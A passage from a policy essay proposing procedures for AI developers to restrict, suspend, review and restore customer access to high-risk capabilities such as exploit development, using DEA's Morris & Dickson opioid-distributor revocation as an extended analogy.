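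The company's expert found the mistake, and DEA's statistician corrected it at the hearing in May 2019. The correction made little difference to the outcome because three reports in four years was too few by any count, as the company admitted. That same month, the company paid $22 million to settle a separate civil claim, according to DEA (2019). In August, the judge who had heard the case recommended revocation.

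DEA did not issue its final decision until May 2023, and the company kept shipping drugs in the meantime. Former officials told Goodman and Mustian (2023, *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked*) that such decisions usually take two years at most. DEA partly blamed the company for the delay, because it had asked for a postponement in March 2020, citing the pandemic and settlement talks.

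By then Morris & Dickson argued that it had reformed. It sent DEA nearly 4,000 suspicious-order reports in one two-month period after the 2018 orders, according to Policy & Medicine, and 41,590 in five years by its own count. These counts don't prove that the reports were good, but the judge called the new compliance measures "impressive". Morris & Dickson (2023) also claimed that DEA's field office had said it was not acting on such reports. The Inspector General found that field offices had lost track of them, which makes the claim easier to believe but doesn't excuse the company for shipping the drugs anyway.

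DEA gave the reforms little weight because they began only after it had taken action. It reasoned that a wholesaler could otherwise ignore the rules for years and pay for proper controls once caught. It also found that the company had not fully accepted responsibility, since its witness spoke of falling short of "best practices" when the company had broken the law. The company objected that it had to admit fault before knowing which allegations DEA had proved. DEA's reasoning is a good case for punishment but a weaker judgement of whether the company was still dangerous in 2023, because DEA refused to reopen the record to consider the company's conduct since the hearing.

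DEA delayed the revocation by 90 days, partly so that pharmacies and patients could find new suppliers, and in June a federal appeals court put it on hold. The two sides settled in February 2024. Morris & Dickson admitted wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations and forfeited $19 million, according to PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* (2024). It also accepted heightened reporting requirements for five years (DEA, 2024). DEA cannot impose fines in these proceedings, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *DEA reaches $19 million administrative settlement for Controlled Substances Act violations* notes, so it could get the money only by agreement.

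While suspended, the company faced closure, so it went to court within a week. Once it could ship again, it could ask for more time without losing anything. An AI developer could instead give a customer limited access while a case is open, which would protect the public and still give the customer a reason to want a quick decision.

### A stepwise procedure for AI access

Suppose that on a Friday night software detects one of Larkfield's testers running an agent against addresses outside the range the firm registered. The software could immediately block that tester from exploit development while still allowing log analysis and patching. OpenAI already does something similar when it reroutes single requests to a fallback model. Speed matters because the developer can't take back answers the model has already given. The agent should still be able to undo its own changes, since stopping it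 halfway could leave a hospital's server in a worse state than letting it finish.

Narrowing access is also a better first step than suspension because most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of a program's 3,000 members misuse their access in a given year, and the software flags 8 of them along with 2% of the honest members, or about 60. Suspending everyone it flags would interrupt about 60 honest customers to stop 8 dishonest ones. That is worthwhile only if leaving one attacker at work during a review does more than 7.5 times as much harm as interrupting one honest customer. It probably does for work on dangerous viruses but may not for malware analysis, and narrowing disrupts honest customers less.

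A person should decide whether to suspend the whole account, using a test like DEA's of whether serious harm is likely before an ordinary review could finish. A stolen login that someone is using to attack a power company would meet that test, but a tester's old mistake would not, even if it was serious.

The main danger is a false alarm in an emergency. Larkfield might be helping a hospital under attack by re-creating the intruder's steps to find out how they got in. Software may flag this as a second attack, and suspending Larkfield's access would deprive the hospital of help when it most needs it. A developer can reduce this risk by having reviewers on call at night who can phone the customer, and by letting defensive work continue while they check. Incident teams should also keep a second tool ready, because no developer can promise never to make this mistake.

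A suspension should lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a reviewer renews it and gives reasons. Otherwise an overworked office could leave an honest firm locked out for weeks. Because an attacker could wait out the suspension, the account should return with limited access, and only a completed review should restore the rest.

The developer should tell the customer within a day what it suspects, including the dates, the user and the rule in question. Morris & Dickson's expert could find DEA's statistical error because DEA had to explain its method. But a full explanation would also show attackers how to avoid detection. The developer can usually describe the conduct without revealing what triggered the alert. It can also delay the notice if sending it would warn a thief who controls the account.

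Larkfield should then be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and doesn't report to the person who made it. The reviewer shouldn't work in sales either, because sales staff would be inclined to favor a large customer. DEA registrants can go to federal court, and in 2018 a court stepped in within six days. An AI customer has no outside appeal that is as easy to use, so a separate reviewer inside the company matters more. Appeals take time from a small number of experts and let more people see the customer's secrets, so the developer could allow only one per decision unless new evidence appears. It could also promise an answer within two weeks.

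If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the developer should restore full access and correct the record. If it was partly right, the developer should write down what Larkfield must change before it can return. Larkfield might have to retrain the tester, route agents through a system that blocks unregistered addresses, and accept more frequent audits for three months. The developer could then restore access one kind of work at a time. US customs reinstated an air carrier in 2024 without such stages, and the carrier had another incident the same day. Demanding a confession, as the DEA does, seems unwise for AI because the evidence is often ambiguous and an innocent firm might confess just to get back to work.

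The last step, telling other developers, stops an expelled customer from moving to another company's model, but it also spreads mistakes. When DEA suspended a West Virginia pharmacy in August 2019, wholesalers ended their agreements to supply it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019). Brushwood recounts in *Red flags turn yellow* that a judge later dissolved the suspension, but the pharmacy had already been struggling for months. Developers should therefore mark an early warning as provisional, and those who receive it should look at the customer's recent activity before cutting off access. Developers should also pass on a successful appeal as quickly as they passed on the warning. These warnings shouldn't include customers who lost access through a policy change.

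### What developers publish about removals

OpenAI has a general appeals process for accounts it has shut down. Customers can use the link in the notice or fill in a form, according to OpenAI's help page on deactivation. The company also sends warnings without shutting down the account, and its *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* points to the same form.

The rules for its security program offer less. The terms let OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund, in its "sole discretion", and mention no appeal. If an individual fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. One security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that the program had rejected them even though the identity check succeeded, and that support had no way to escalate the case. The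 researcher said Anthropic's program had verified them instantly. A single complaint doesn't show who was right, but a company will be slow to find its mistakes if its staff can't explain refusals.

Anthropic evidently hears appeals too, since its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions consulting a customer's identity records to review one. A customer deciding whether to rely on a verified tier would also want to know, for example, who hears the appeal, how long it takes and what access they keep in the meantime.

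### What revocation cannot undo

When DEA suspends or revokes a registration, it can put the registrant's drugs under seal, and the government keeps them once the revocation is final. A developer can't seize exploit code or a laboratory plan, but it can use its records to work out what the customer obtained and warn the people at risk. If Larkfield's tester got a working exploit for a hospital's scanner, the hospital and the scanner's maker need to know, even if the developer has already closed the account.

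An expelled customer may also come back under another name. Morris & Dickson argued that it had done nothing wrong at its second registered site, but DEA treated both sites as one enterprise because they shared owners and managers. Otherwise the company could have moved its business to the second site. Since 2021 DEA has also been able to bar people with a history of suspensions or revocations from registering again.

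A developer can compare new applicants' owners and directors with those of customers it has removed. This works for firms but misses employees. If Larkfield dismisses the tester, a security company with 5,000 staff might hire them, and its administrator could add them to an approved account without the developer ever checking their name. To prevent this, the developer would have to verify every user, which costs more and intrudes further on people's privacy. It would also have to decide how long a person's misconduct should count against them when they change jobs. Even then, the tester could borrow a colleague's login or use an open-weight model.

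### Approvals that expire and approvals that last

If approvals expire, customers have to show that they still qualify. Otherwise, the developer has to notice a problem and then justify acting on it. Suppose a customer changes owners and tells nobody. If approvals last a year and such sales happen at random times, the developer will review the new owner after six months on average, but it may never do so if approvals are open-ended.

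At two hours per review, renewing 3,000 customers a year would take 6,000 hours, the work of three to four full-time reviewers. If the developer doesn't hire them, it will end up approving renewals without reading them. Customers also lose some certainty, since a firm with three months left on its approval can't safely promise a client nine months of work. But the chip plants' open-ended approvals also turned out to offer little certainty.

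An expiry date has little effect if access continues while the authority is still deciding. FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved* notes that the recommendation to revoke Morris & Dickson's registrations awaited a decision under three successive administrators, and DEA had to refuse any pending renewal as well in its final order. A developer should set a deadline for its own decision and reduce access if the customer hasn't supplied what it asked for, but not merely because its own staff are late.

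Developers can also use expiry to avoid the revocation procedure. A developer that suspects a customer but can't prove anything may prefer to let the approval run out, which requires no accusation or evidence. The customer loses the same access either way, so a developer that refuses to renew should give its reasons and allow an appeal, as it would for a revocation.

In exploit development and dangerous biology, one bad customer can do enough harm to justify making every customer reapply after a fixed term. Customers doing ordinary defensive work could keep their access without reapplying, as long as software confirms that the account's security settings and the company's ownership haven't changed and a person reviews each customer every few years.
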